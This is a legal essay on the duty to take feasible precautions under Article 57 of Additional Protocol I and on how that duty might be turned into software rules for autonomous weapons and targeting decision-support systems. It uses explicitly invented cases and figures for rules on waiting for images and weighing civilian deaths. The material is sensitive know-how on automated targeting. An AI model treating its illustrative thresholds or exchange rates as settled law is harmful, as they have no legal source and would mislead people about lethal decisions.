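# Turning the duty to take feasible precautions into decision procedures for autonomous weapons

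## What the law requires before an attack

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits how the parties to a war may fight. Much of it protects civilians near something the enemy wants to destroy. Soldiers may lawfully attack an ammunition depot even when they expect the explosion to hurt people nearby, but they must first take steps to check what they are attacking and limit the harm. Lawyers call these steps precautions in attack. The main written list of them is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Schmitt (2024), in *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka*, a study of targeting law built around an invented war, counts 174 states that have joined the treaty.

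Armed forces now use software to find targets, and some weapons pick their own targets after launch. This raises the questions of whether a machine could take the precautions, or help a person take them, and whether anyone could check afterwards that it had. Article 57 looks like a good candidate for automation because it reads as a series of steps, though some steps would be much easier to turn into a procedure than others.

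### The steps of Article 57

*Additional Protocol I of 1977* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 1977) opens its list of precautions with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects. This duty covers all military operations, while the rest of the list concerns attacks, meaning acts of violence against the enemy. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) counts troop movements, manoeuvres and retreats among these operations. *Challenges of 21st Century Warfare* (International Law Association study group, 2017) describes constant care as a continuous duty of diligence that demands more as the risk to civilians rises. Such a duty is an awkward starting point for a programmer because it has no single output. A system that looks for civilians only after someone has proposed a target does not satisfy it.

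Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, that it is not specially protected (as hospitals are) and that no other rule of the treaty forbids attacking it. A precaution is feasible if it is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. The ICRC describes the word "feasible" as the main source of controversy about these duties.

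An object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. By its nature, location, purpose or use, it must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Because those circumstances change, a correct assessment can go out of date. A school that soldiers used as a barracks last week may be an ordinary school again today. If there is doubt about whether a school, a house or a place of worship is serving the enemy's military action, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it is not. Before attacking a person, the attacker must establish that the person is a combatant or a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting. Quéguiner reads verification as a duty of effort, which an attacker breaches by acting on mere suspicion but not by making an honest and careful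 mistake.

After identifying a lawful target, the attacker must take all feasible precautions in choosing the means of attack (the weapon) and the methods (how it is used) to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm. Incidental harm is the death, injury or damage that an attack on a military objective causes to civilians and civilian objects. Quéguiner gives timing as an example of a method. In the Second World War, the Allies bombed factories in occupied countries on days and at hours when the workers were away, though Quéguiner adds that the motive was mostly to protect compatriots. Because this step is a comparison, the attacker needs harm forecasts for the alternatives as well as for one weapon at one hour.

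The attacker must also refrain from any attack whose expected incidental harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This is the proportionality rule, though it does not contain the word "proportionate". According to the study group, the ICRC's original draft used that word, but some states would not accept it, and the negotiators settled on "excessive". The harm and the advantage are both forecasts, so lawyers judge the decision by what the commander knew or should have known beforehand. Foreseeable indirect effects count too. A power station that supplies both a barracks and a town may be a military objective, but the town's loss of electricity still counts as incidental harm.

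The proportionality rule gives no scale for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and some commentators object that the two have no common unit. The study group found this less troubling because human rights law also balances unlike things. It took as its standard the judgement of a reasonable military commander, which may work for a court but gives a programmer very little guidance. Henckaerts (2005), in *Study on customary international humanitarian law*, reported that states widely support the principle but that their practice is no clearer than the treaty on how to strike the balance. Anyone who writes a numerical threshold into software therefore has to get the number from outside the law.

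If it turns out that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the incidental harm would be excessive, the attacker must also call off the attack or suspend it. The rule does not specify who must do this, but Quéguiner reads it as binding people at every level, especially those who carry out the attack, because they may notice what the planners missed. According to NATO, a pilot in 1999 had already released a weapon at a radar site when he saw a church nearby and steered the weapon into the woods.

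Attackers must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians "unless circumstances do not permit". The treaty uses this phrase to qualify the duty to warn, rather than the word "feasible". The study group reads the clause as a presumption in favour of warning, with an exception mainly for attacks that depend on surprise. Civilians who stay after a warning remain civilians, and the attacker must still count them in the forecast of harm.

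Last, when several military objectives would yield a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. Quéguiner gives the example of choosing between a telephone exchange and transmission lines far from any population centre. The treaty requires only a "similar" advantage, so the clause has some practical use despite the common objection that two targets rarely offer an identical one.

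### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Article 57, which covers precautions, also contains parts of the rules on distinction and proportionality, which is probably why people so often confuse the three. Distinction allows an attacker to target combatants and military objectives, but never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality limits the harm that an attack on a lawful target may cause to civilians. Precautions require the attacker to make an effort to apply both rules correctly, and to reduce civilian harm even when it would fall below the proportionality limit.

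The rules also differ in how strictly they bind. The study group quotes the chair of one session at an ICRC expert meeting, who called the ban on indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule absolute and the duty to take precautions relative. A force with live video of the target has to keep watching it, but a force without that equipment does not breach the duty by failing to do so. Even without video, a force may not attack if it cannot establish that the target is military.

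A hypothetical case shows why the separation matters. An attacker wants to destroy a large ammunition store beside a row of workshops. A heavy bomb at midday would destroy it and, by the attacker's estimate, kill four civilians. A smaller weapon, also available, would destroy the store just as surely after the workshops close, with no expected civilian deaths. Waiting carries no military disadvantage, because the enemy will not move the ammunition for a week. The store is a military objective, so the attack respects distinction. If a reasonable commander would not consider four deaths excessive for the loss of the enemy's main stock, the midday attack also satisfies the proportionality rule. It is still unlawful, because the attacker could feasibly have avoided all four deaths. If the attacker had no smaller weapons left and the enemy were due to move the ammunition within the hour, the same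 midday attack might be lawful.

Danielle Infeld, whom Quéguiner quotes, argued in 1992 that the law regulates which targets an attacker may choose but leaves the choice of weapon free, subject to the balancing of harm and advantage. Quéguiner disagrees, and the text supports this position, because the separate clause on means and methods would be redundant if passing the proportionality test were enough. The study group came to the same view in 2017. States do not have to buy the most precise weapons on the market, but the study group considers the use of a precision-guided weapon compulsory where it is feasible and would reduce civilian casualties. It extended that reasoning to drones and to possible future autonomous weapons.

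For software the consequence is quite concrete. A program that checks only whether predicted deaths fall under a ceiling would approve the midday attack.

### States outside the treaty, and the defender

Additional Protocol I binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States and Israel have not. Most of the same obligations still apply to them through customary law, which consists of rules that states follow in practice and regard as legally binding. As Henckaerts explains, these rules bind every state whether or not it has ratified a treaty. Rules 15 to 21 of the ICRC's study of customary law restate Article 57 almost clause by clause, with some changes of wording.

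| Step | Article 57 | Customary rule | What the customary wording changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant care | 57(1) | 15 | Adds a general duty to take all feasible precautions |
| Verification | 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 | Falls on "each party to the conflict", not on planners and deciders |
| Means and methods | 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 | Same change of addressee |
| No excessive harm | 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14 and 18 | Rule 14 holds the ban; Rule 18 adds a duty to assess the expected harm |
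| Cancel or suspend | 57(2)(b) | 19 | "Do everything feasible to cancel", where the treaty has a flat duty |
| Warning | 57(2)(c) | 20 | Falls on "each party to the conflict" |
| Choice of target | 57(3) | 21 | No change |

Rule 18 matters most for a decision procedure. The treaty only implies the duty to estimate harm, but the customary rule states it outright. An attacker who could have made an estimate and did not is therefore in breach even if nobody gets hurt. The study lists all of these rules as applying in both wars between states and civil wars, except Rule 21, which only "arguably" applies in civil wars.

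*Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2005) traces the principle to a 1907 convention on naval bombardment and notes that no state has entered a reservation to Article 57(1). However, the study is the ICRC's interpretation of what states do, and states can contest it. Schmitt, whose workshop included military lawyers from the United States and Israel, argues that many of the Protocol's rules on the conduct of hostilities reflect customary law, but cautions that some states object to particular rules or parts of them.

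*The Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities in Additional Protocol I* (2011), a review of official American references, found no single authoritative list of the provisions that the United States accepts, so the American position has to be pieced together. That position is fairly well documented on two steps. The review cites a 2009 letter in which the State Department's legal adviser called the clause on means and methods an accurate statement of a fundamental principle of the law of war. In 2023, the Department of Defense added a section to its *Law of War Manual* that treats feasible precautions to verify a target as an obligation.

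Under Article 58, the defending side must also, to the maximum extent feasible, move civilians away from military objectives and avoid placing those objectives in or near densely populated areas. If it fails to do so, the attacker must still take every precaution in Article 57, as Article 51 requires.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and attribute it to the US Department of Defense, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, among others. Under the US version, a weapon that an operator can override still counts as autonomous. A United Nations expert group recently agreed on similar wording for lethal systems. The definition is broad enough to include landmines and missile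 interceptors that armies have had for decades, and it does not require artificial intelligence.

Britain's defence ministry used to define "autonomous" more narrowly, as able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and on that basis stated that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The broad definition is more useful for Article 57, because the duty to verify a target does not depend on how sophisticated the weapon is.

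A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or describes targets or weapons for a person who decides. It might mark buildings in satellite images as possible depots, or estimate how many civilians a given weapon would harm. An autonomous weapon could use the same image-recognition program, but no person would decide on each target after the program had produced its answer. Lawyers dispute whether a human being has to take the precautions, but a decision-support system at least has a person in place to take them.

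Most of the recent evidence about automated targeting concerns decision-support systems, and only part of it applies to autonomous weapons. Evidence about faults in the software or its data applies well. If a database still lists a clinic as a barracks, a weapon that relies on the database will also treat the clinic as a barracks. Findings about the people who review the software's proposals don't apply in the same way, because no one reviews an autonomous weapon's choice of targets after activation.

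Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of which are really civilian objects. Reviewers reject 40 of those 50 and approve everything else, so the force carries out 960 attacks, ten of them on civilian objects, an error rate of about 1 percent. Without reviewers, the same software would have attacked all 50, an error rate of 5 percent. If the reviewers had been hurried and caught only five, the rate would have been about 4.5 percent, and removing them would have made little difference. An investigator cannot tell these cases apart by counting mistaken attacks alone, and also needs the record of what the software proposed and what the reviewers rejected.

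Even a complete record would leave a gap, because decision-support software and autonomous weapons may rely on different information. The software often works from stored images and reports before an attack, whereas an autonomous weapon may have to recognise its target at the scene, using its own sensors, some time after a person last looked.

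## What "feasible" means and how it could be written as a rule

Article 57 requires attackers to do what is feasible when they verify a target and when they choose means and methods of attack. Anyone coding either duty would first have to decide what "feasible" means, and the treaty's negotiators left much of that open.

Yashyna (2018), in *Precautions in Attack Under International Humanitarian Law*, traces the choice of "feasible" through the records of the conference that negotiated Additional Protocol I between 1974 and 1977. One draft of the verification duty required attackers to "ensure" that a target was military, and another required them to take "all reasonable steps to ensure" it. The delegates did not want an absolute duty, but many found "reasonable" too subjective. Most preferred "feasible", which their committee reported to mean "that which is practicable or practically possible".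 The negotiators kept "reasonable" for Article 57(4), on operations at sea and in the air, where ICRC commentators read it as slightly less demanding than "feasible".

The treaty does not define "feasible", so some states supplied a definition when they joined. Italy did so in 1986, the Netherlands in 1987, Spain in 1989, Canada in 1990, Germany in 1991, Britain in 1998 and Ireland in 1999. They repeated the committee's wording and added that feasibility depends on "all circumstances ruling at the time", both humanitarian and military.

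Article 3(10) of the 1996 amended mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons contains the same definition. The protocol governs mines and booby-traps rather than attacks in general, but lawyers also use its definition for Article 57. It gives examples of relevant circumstances: the effect of a minefield on local civilians for as long as it exists, possible protective measures such as fences and signs, the available alternatives, and the military need for the minefield. A programmer could treat these as inputs, but the protocol assigns them no weights.

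The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission said in 2004 that the law does not require precautions that are "practically impossible". That still leaves a wide range between precautions that impose no burden and ones that nobody could carry out.

### The dispute over the American manual

According to Newton, in *Framing Thoughts on the DoD Law of War Manual and this Commentary*, the US Department of Defense published the first edition of its manual in June 2015. Under that edition, if a commander determined that a precaution would create "operational risk (i.e., a risk of failing to accomplish the mission)" or more danger to the commander's own forces, the precaution "would not be feasible and would not be required". That passage set no minimum level of risk.

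*DOD’s Unbalanced Stance on Precautions Against Harming Civilians*, published that year on the law and security forum Just Security, objected that the department apparently took "feasible" to mean "risk-free". It argued that a commander has to weigh humanitarian and military considerations against each other, since the accepted definition mentions both. Under the manual, humanitarian considerations could prevail only when there were no military considerations, which hardly ever happens.

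The critique's test case is an insurgent leader asleep at home with five young children. A missile would certainly kill all six. A night raid would spare the children, but with a small risk that the leader would wake and attack a soldier or, in a second version of the case, escape. Even if the law would not consider the children's deaths excessive, the raid looks like exactly the kind of precaution that Article 57 requires. Under the 2015 sentence, the commander could order the missile in both versions without comparing the children's certain deaths with the small risk.

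The department's only support for the sentence was a 1991 Army statement that feasible precautions are reasonable ones, "consistent with mission accomplishment and allowable risk to attacking forces". That statement is weak authority, because "allowable risk" presumably means that some risk is acceptable. Other military sources weighed against the sentence. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had written that circumstances permit a warning if it would spare civilians more than it would weaken the attack. Under British doctrine, commanders could consider their weapon stocks, the time available and the danger to their troops, but might sometimes have to accept more danger to spare civilians. In a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, experts agreed that "some risks have to be accepted in light of humanitarian considerations".

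*Weak Spots for Human Rights Protections in Defense Department Law of War*, by the American advocacy group Human Rights First, made the broader complaint that the military could probably skip a precaution merely because it was more expensive or less convenient. The sentence on operational risk does not go that far, since it does not mention money or convenience.

The department revised the manual twice in 2016, on 31 May and 13 December. A later commentary in Just Security reported with approval that the December revision greatly expanded the section on precautions. In the new text, the department confirmed that attackers must take feasible precautions even when they do not expect excessive harm. It also told commanders to pick the least dangerous of several equivalent targets, "provided that all other factors are equal", and to count civilians in or near a military objective when judging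 proportionality. This may have changed little for troops in the field. Baldor wrote in the Associated Press report *New war rules emphasize need to avoid civilian casualties* that the listed precautions reflected what commanders were already doing in places such as Iraq and Syria.

It is much less clear that the department gave up its position on risk. In Just Security's *Initial Observations on the Law of War Manual Revision*, a reviewer who saw the new provisions shortly before their release welcomed the emphasis on precautions but did not count the removal of the operational-risk sentence among the improvements. In the reviewer's summary, commanders must try to reduce civilian risk as long as this does not compromise the effectiveness of their operations. Read strictly, that is close to the 2015 position. The reviewer was also surprised that the new list of precautions left out verifying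 the target, which the Department of Defense added in its third update in July 2023. The department appears not to have revised the manual again by December 2026.

### Three rules and a twenty-minute wait

The dispute suggests three ways to write feasibility as a decision rule. None of them is an official formula.

- **Veto rule:** skip the precaution if it adds any risk to the mission or to the attacker's own forces. This is the 2015 sentence taken literally.
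- **Balancing rule:** take the precaution if the expected gain for civilians outweighs the expected military cost. The 2015 critique and the Joint Chiefs' test for warnings both work this way.
- **Serious-cost rule:** take every practicable precaution unless its military cost is serious. The Harvard experts come closest to this, since they accepted that "excessive" risks to aircraft and crews could make a precaution unfeasible.

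In an invented case, a force believes that a building is an enemy command post but estimates a 10 percent chance that it is civilian. If the force waits 20 minutes for a fresh image, that chance falls to 2 percent, but there is a 5 percent chance that the enemy staff will leave in the meantime. We assume that a 10 percent doubt does not by itself forbid the attack, which is a separate question.

Waiting for the image lowers the share of attacked buildings that are civilian from 10 to 2 percent because the force can rule out most of the civilian buildings before it attacks. In 1,000 such cases, 900 might be real command posts and 100 civilian buildings. A force that never waits attacks all 1,000. A force that always waits recognizes 83 of the civilian buildings from the image and leaves them alone, but it also loses 45 of the command posts because their staff have gone. It then attacks 855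 command posts and 17 civilian buildings, and 17 out of 872 is about 2 percent.

Under the veto rule, the force attacks at once because the 5 percent chance of losing the target is more than zero. The 83 buildings do not affect the decision. The force would also attack at once if the chance were one in a thousand.

To apply the balancing rule, the force must judge how bad each outcome is. Suppose every mistaken attack would kill four civilians. Waiting then prevents 332 deaths in the 1,000 cases and loses 45 targets, or about 7.4 deaths prevented for each target lost. The force should wait unless it considers losing one command post worse than about seven civilian deaths. That decision seems easy for an ordinary command post, but it would be harder if the staff inside were about to order an assault on a town.

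Under the serious-cost rule, the force must wait unless waiting creates a serious chance of losing the target. Here that chance is 5 percent, so the force must wait if it sets the threshold for "serious" at 10 percent and may attack if it sets it at 3 percent. The table uses the 10 percent threshold and varies the facts.

| Case | Veto rule | Balancing rule | Serious-cost rule |
|---|---|---|---|
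| Original case | Attack now | Wait if losing a target is less bad than 7.4 deaths | Wait |
| No chance that the target leaves | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| The image cuts the chance of a civilian building only to 9 percent | Attack now | Wait if losing a target is less bad than 1.4 deaths | Wait |
| The image is as good as in the original case, but the chance that the target leaves is 50 percent | Attack now | Wait if losing a target is less bad than 0.7 deaths | Attack now |

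The three rules agree on waiting only when the delay has no downside, as with the ammunition store beside the workshops. The third row shows a weakness of the serious-cost rule, which makes the force wait for a nearly useless image because it doesn't take into account how much the precaution would achieve. Repetition causes a similar problem. After the first image, the force could wait for another, again with a 5 percent chance of losing the target. Each wait is within the 10 percent limit, but after five waits the force would have lost almost a quarter of its targets. The programmer would have to apply the limit to the total delay.

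The balancing rule does not need a separate limit on how many images to take. If a second image identified half of the remaining 17 civilian buildings, it would prevent about 34 deaths but lose another 43 targets, which is less than one death prevented for each target lost.

Several of the numbers in this example have no source in the law. No treaty sets how many civilian lives a command post is worth, or how to weigh civilian lives against those of the attacker's own soldiers, which the insurgent case would require. No treaty defines when a disadvantage becomes serious, either. It is also unclear whether a target that drives away counts as lost. If the force finds two-thirds of the departed staff again the next day, only 15 of the 45 have escaped, and the force should then wait unless losing a target is worse than 22 deaths. Two programmers could both implement the balancing rule faithfully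 and get opposite verdicts because only one of them accounted for staff found the next day.

The 10 percent figure may be the least reliable number in the calculation. If it is an uncalibrated score from an image classifier, the result is no better than a guess.

### Whether better equipment raises the duty

The force in the example can wait for an image only because it has a drone or satellite that can take one. A force without either does not have that option. Yashyna concludes that technologically advanced and less advanced forces should meet different standards because they have different equipment. It may be more exact to say that the same standard requires different precautions of them, since "all circumstances ruling at the time" include the equipment a force has available.

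Better software can have the same effect by reducing the military loss from taking a precaution. Suppose a new program delivers the fresh image and its analysis in two minutes instead of 20, and the chance that the target leaves falls to about half a percent. By waiting, the force now loses four or five command posts in 1,000 cases and still prevents 332 deaths. Under the balancing rule, it would have to wait for nearly any target, including some for which 20 minutes would have been too long. Under the veto rule, it still would not have to wait, because half a percent is still a risk. A force that follows the veto rule could keep improving its sensors for years without taking on any new duty, unless the improvement removed the risk entirely.

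One objection is that this punishes the better-equipped side. A force that buys drones takes on duties its enemy does not have, so it might prefer not to use the drones. The incentive is real but probably weak, because armies buy sensors mainly to find the enemy. A commander who left a drone behind to avoid seeing civilians would also have trouble showing that they took constant care.

Equipment that a military owns may not be available when it is needed. One drone cannot watch ten buildings at once, and the British doctrine lets a commander consider likely future demands as well as present stocks. Software that decides whether obtaining an image is feasible would therefore need data on who else is waiting for the drone and how urgent their requests are. Some gains from technology may also be lost because a faster pace of attacks leaves less time for any precaution.

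The International Law Association's study group accepted the principle that a state could become obliged to use an autonomous weapon when it extended its reasoning on precision-guided weapons to possible future autonomous ones. For example, a state might already own an autonomous weapon that mistakenly attacks civilian objects in 1 percent of its attacks, while the state's pilots do so in 3 percent. If both are available, cost the same and destroy the target equally well, the balancing rule and the serious-cost rule both seem to require using the autonomous weapon.

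Several considerations narrow the obligation. The 1 percent would have to hold in the kind of place where the state means to attack, and a figure from desert trials is weak evidence of how the weapon would perform in a city. It would also have to cover all incidental harm, because a weapon that identifies its targets better but carries a larger warhead may kill more civilians. If nobody can recall the weapon after launch, the state also loses the chance to call off the attack when civilians come into view.

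The comparison also leaves out the option of running the same recognition software as a decision-support system, with a person checking each proposal. If this reduced mistakes to half a percent and there was time for the checks, the state would have to use the software but keep the person. The duty would favour full autonomy only where the person made the results worse or caused too much delay. The same reasoning can rule out an autonomous weapon when a feasible alternative with a person in charge would spare more civilians. Lawyers who think that a human must take the precautions would reject the comparison of error rates altogether.

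Those who do accept it can find some support in a review of NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, which a committee prepared for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal. The committee wrote that a small number of failures does not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they worked in a very high percentage of cases. That makes a weapon's overall record relevant, but it does not excuse a commander who skipped a feasible check before a particular attack.

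### Putting an open standard into numbers

Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, argues that the use of AI will push armed forces to put numbers on legal terms that have none. The law of targeting leaves commanders a wide margin of judgement, but software needs parameters. Vestner suggests that a force could set a minimum success rate for precautions, such as 20 percent. The force might then treat a precaution as not feasible if its chance of preventing civilian harm fell below that rate and it also conflicted sharply with military constraints.

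The result in this example depends on what the programmer measures. A precaution with a 15 percent chance of saving 40 people would fail the test, although it saves six on average, while one with a 30 percent chance of saving a single person would pass. The force could fix this by counting expected lives saved instead, but it would then need the exchange rate that the treaty does not provide.

Many lawyers consider the vagueness of "feasible" useful. A. P. V. Rogers, whom Yashyna quotes, conceded in 1982 that critics were right to call the word vague, but argued that an unambiguous text would either protect civilians too little or be too rigid for the variety of war. Vaios Koutroulis, whom she also cites, holds that nobody can list in advance the means and methods that every situation requires. A waiting time that suits a depot in open country could be far too short for a building in a crowded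 city. Vestner points out that states also resist clearer rules for a less principled reason, which is that they like the freedom unclear law gives them.

Commanders already work with numbers. Before an attack, American planners can prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm that a given weapon would cause at a given place and time. According to Vestner, the method generally has five levels and uses empirical data and modelling to estimate how many civilians the attack may injure or kill. One American program estimates the number of non-combatants in an area from the types of vehicles there. Armed forces also set fixed limits in their rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. For example, a commander might forbid attacks based on images more than 30 minutes old.

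This reply is right about practice, but that practice still relies on a commander's judgment. The collateral damage estimate informs a commander, who decides whether the harm is acceptable. The limit on old images is a minimum requirement, so a commander who sees buses arriving at the building is expected to look again even if the latest image is only 29 minutes old. A threshold inside an autonomous weapon would have to set that minimum and also determine when the weapon may stop looking.

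Vestner expects the numerical thresholds to spread. Allies may share them, and armed forces may find it simpler to use them in attacks that involve no AI as well. The law would then become more definite without anyone renegotiating the treaty. That could help investigators by giving them a standard to check decisions against. But it could also entrench a poor interpretation, and the veto rule is by far the easiest of the three to code because it needs only one input and no exchange rate, and always returns a clear answer.

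A force could avoid some of this by letting software decide that a precaution is feasible, but never that it is unfeasible. The program might automatically hold an attack whenever a fresh image would clearly help and waiting would have almost no drawback. It would pass every closer case to a person, together with its estimates. This is straightforward with a decision-support system, but an autonomous weapon has nobody to ask after activation, so its designers would need a default for the closer cases. Not attacking would protect civilians best, but it is also the default that a military buyer would find hardest to accept.

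## Who must take the precautions, and when

A commander who activates an autonomous weapon no longer controls exactly what it will hit. Either people take all the precautions before activation, or the weapon takes some of them afterwards. Lawyers disagree about whether the law allows the second option. The dispute starts from the opening words of Article 57(2), which require "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target, choose the means and refrain from excessive attacks.

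### An analysis or an analyst

Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor, argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis and does not require human judgement in the targeting decision. In his view, if an autonomous weapon can satisfy every required precaution where the force uses it, the attack is lawful even without meaningful human control. He therefore relies heavily on the weapons review, the legal examination of a new weapon before use. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher took a similar position in 2013. They pointed out that people are always involved, because someone decides how to program the weapon and when to launch it. They also argued that a weapon that is bad at telling civilians from soldiers could still be lawful where there are no civilians, such as in a remote desert or on the open sea.

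This reading fits the rule's purpose of protecting civilians. A family whose house is hit by mistake is no better off if a person made the mistake rather than a machine. Commanders also rely on instruments and on other people's work all the time, and nobody thinks an officer must verify a building by looking at it personally.

The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025 and revised that December, argues that the rules presuppose human judgement about the particular context. States and armed groups are abstract entities, so only people can apply the law on their behalf. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but a person has to judge whether the target is a military objective and whether the machine's work is good enough for the attack in question.

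The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to sell them remains protected from attack, while one who wants to help the enemy is taking a direct part in the fighting and is a lawful target for as long as that lasts. A sensor would record the same behaviour in both cases. This shows that the judgement is hard, but it is weaker evidence that only a human can make it, since a human guard may not know the thief's motive either. Better software could also weaken the argument that the judgement requires a human.

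The ICRC's point about military advantage depends less on how good the software is. The value of destroying a particular radar changes with the wider campaign, and a weapon circling overhead may have no information about the campaign. Someone could send it that information, but then a person is again supplying part of the assessment.

Neither side treats the weapon as responsible for obeying the law, and the ICRC notes that a human always makes the decision to launch. The two sides disagree about whether a commander can fulfil the duty by launching a weapon that will complete the analysis later, without human supervision.

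Vincent Boulanin and colleagues at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, took an intermediate position in 2021. They treated the duties as human ones but accepted that people can carry them out in advance and with a machine's help, as long as the users can reliably foresee the weapon's effects, run the operation in line with the law and trace what happened back to human decisions. This is probably the most useful version for anyone writing a procedure, because tests can help to show how well a commander can predict what the weapon will do in the circumstances at hand.

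### One attack from design to impact

In a hypothetical case, a force wants to destroy ten mobile radars in the enemy's air defences. It has a group of small autonomous aircraft that search an assigned area for vehicles matching a stored target profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle, and then strike them. The force plans to search 100 square kilometres from 9:00 to 12:00.

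| Point | Who acts | Information available | What can still be done for civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, years earlier | Engineers and the officials who approve the weapon | Test results, but not the place of the attack | Narrow the target profile; build in recall and self-deactivation |
| Planning, the day before | The commander's staff | Maps, intelligence, protected sites, expected civilian traffic | Verify that radars are there; choose another weapon, area or hour; plan a warning |
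| Activation, 9:00 | The commander | The newest images, the weather, the weapon's test record | Delay, shrink the area or refuse |
| Search, 9:00 to 12:00 | The weapon, and an operator if there is a link | Sensor readings and any new reports | Withhold strikes; recall the weapon through the link |
| Engagement, say 10:40 | The weapon | A match with the profile at one place and moment | Hold fire if a programmed check fails |

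Precautions taken at the design stage apply to every later attack, but the engineers do not know where those attacks will take place. A target profile that works in open country may match a crane or a fairground lorry in a town. In the ICRC's view, a safety feature such as self-deactivation does not alone satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. The commander must still decide whether the feature is enough for each attack.

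The planners have the widest choice, because they can still send a crewed aircraft or wait for the roads to empty. The ICRC adds the condition that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot excuse the force from a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. Suppose the small aircraft strike too quickly for anyone to intervene, while a pilot with the same chance of success could have broken off the attack. The planners cannot pick the small aircraft and then call intervention unfeasible. They have to compare the weapons beforehand, and the rules may require them to send the pilot.

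The ICRC expects a commander activating the weapon to understand what its sensors measure, how darkness or weather affects them, how the enemy might deceive them and what else in the area could match the target profile. In the ICRC's view, a commander who does not know what could trigger a strike is launching an indiscriminate attack. This is a demanding standard for a busy headquarters. A short sheet listing the conditions in which the weapon was tested might be enough for a simple radar-seeking weapon, but probably not for one whose software keeps learning after launch.

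During the search, the weapon may have the most recent information, but only of the kinds its sensors can measure. The ICRC holds that attackers must keep collecting and analysing information until launch and, where feasible, during the attack, and that instructions issued in advance are not enough on their own. If the force has kept a communications link, an operator can act on a report that refugees have started to cross the area. Without a link, the weapon will respond to the refugees only if its designers anticipated a similar situation.

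At 10:40, one aircraft finds a match. It may detect people beside the vehicle whom nobody at headquarters knows about. Headquarters may know that the enemy's air defences collapsed at 10:00 and that the radar is now worth much less, but the aircraft does not have that information. Applying the proportionality rule requires both facts. The force can combine them through a communications link, or the commander can set the limits so tightly at 9:00 that neither fact is likely to change the result of the assessment. Otherwise the aircraft will strike on the basis of an assessment that may be out of date.

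### How much can change before the strike

Other weapons also leave a gap between the decision and the impact. A cruise missile can fly for more than an hour, and nobody concludes that its user made no judgement. But that user has chosen a specific target and place. The user of an autonomous weapon chooses a target description, an area and a period, and does not know which object will trigger the strike, or when. The ICRC claims only that this creates difficulties that other weapons do not create, or not to the same degree.

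The difficulty grows with how quickly the facts change. Suppose civilian lorries borrowed by an army stay in military use for ten hours on average, and each is equally likely to go back to its owner in any given minute. The chance that a lorry is no longer a military objective *t* hours after the last check is 1 − e^(−*t*/10), which is about 5 percent after half an hour and 26 percent after three hours. For a military radar that stays in service for 10,000 hours on average, the chance after three hours is 0.03 percent. A three-hour delay would therefore make an attack on the lorries reckless but would hardly affect the classification of the radars.

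The calculation is too simple, because changes in status often happen at the same time. A ceasefire or a retreat might return most of the lorries to civilian use within an hour. The calculation also covers only the status of the target, not whether civilians are nearby. A family can park next to a radar at any time, even if the radar has been identified with certainty.

Lawyers also disagree about what counts as the "attack" when one activation leads to several strikes. Suppose nine of the ten radars stand in empty fields and the tenth stands next to a market, where a strike would be expected to kill eight people. If the attack is the whole operation from activation onwards, the commander weighs eight deaths against ten radars, which might be acceptable. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander weighs the eight deaths against one radar, which might not be acceptable.

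It matters just as much when a separate attack begins. If it begins only when the weapon selects a target, no person is planning or deciding anything at that moment, so either the weapon completes the analysis, as Jensen would allow, or it isn't completed. The ICRC avoids this result by treating each engagement as a separate attack that begins at activation. The commander must then assess every possible strike separately and in advance, for the whole area and period, including all reasonably foreseeable changes.

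Part of the ICRC's support for this reading is circular. It argues that the reading fits the requirement that humans make the legal assessments, but Jensen disputes that requirement. The ICRC also argues independently from the 1996 amended mines protocol, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine. The analogy is good because a mine, like an autonomous weapon, waits for something to trigger it. A sceptic could answer that states had to write those rules specially for mines.

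The ICRC does allow a commander to consider strikes together when they form a concerted attack on one composite target, such as an air-defence system. The commander in the invented case could therefore weigh the tenth radar's destruction by how much it helps disable the whole system, but would have to judge strikes on ten unrelated supply lorries one at a time.

Taken literally, a duty to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful would rule out every weapon, because there is always some chance of a mistake. The words "reasonably foreseeable" prevent that result, but the commander cannot determine from them whether a 1 percent chance of hitting a school bus is small enough.

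### Limits on targets, time, area and number of strikes

The ICRC argues that a commander can make this advance assessment only under strict limits, which reduce the number of possible outcomes. It wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons in several ways:

- **Target type:** only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships.
- **Duration and area:** a limited period of operation and a limited geographic area.
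- **Scale:** a maximum number of engagements.
- **Situation:** only places where civilians and civilian objects are not present.
- **Supervision:** a person who can oversee the weapon, intervene and deactivate it where feasible, and otherwise an effective self-destruction or neutralisation mechanism.

It would also ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people directly.

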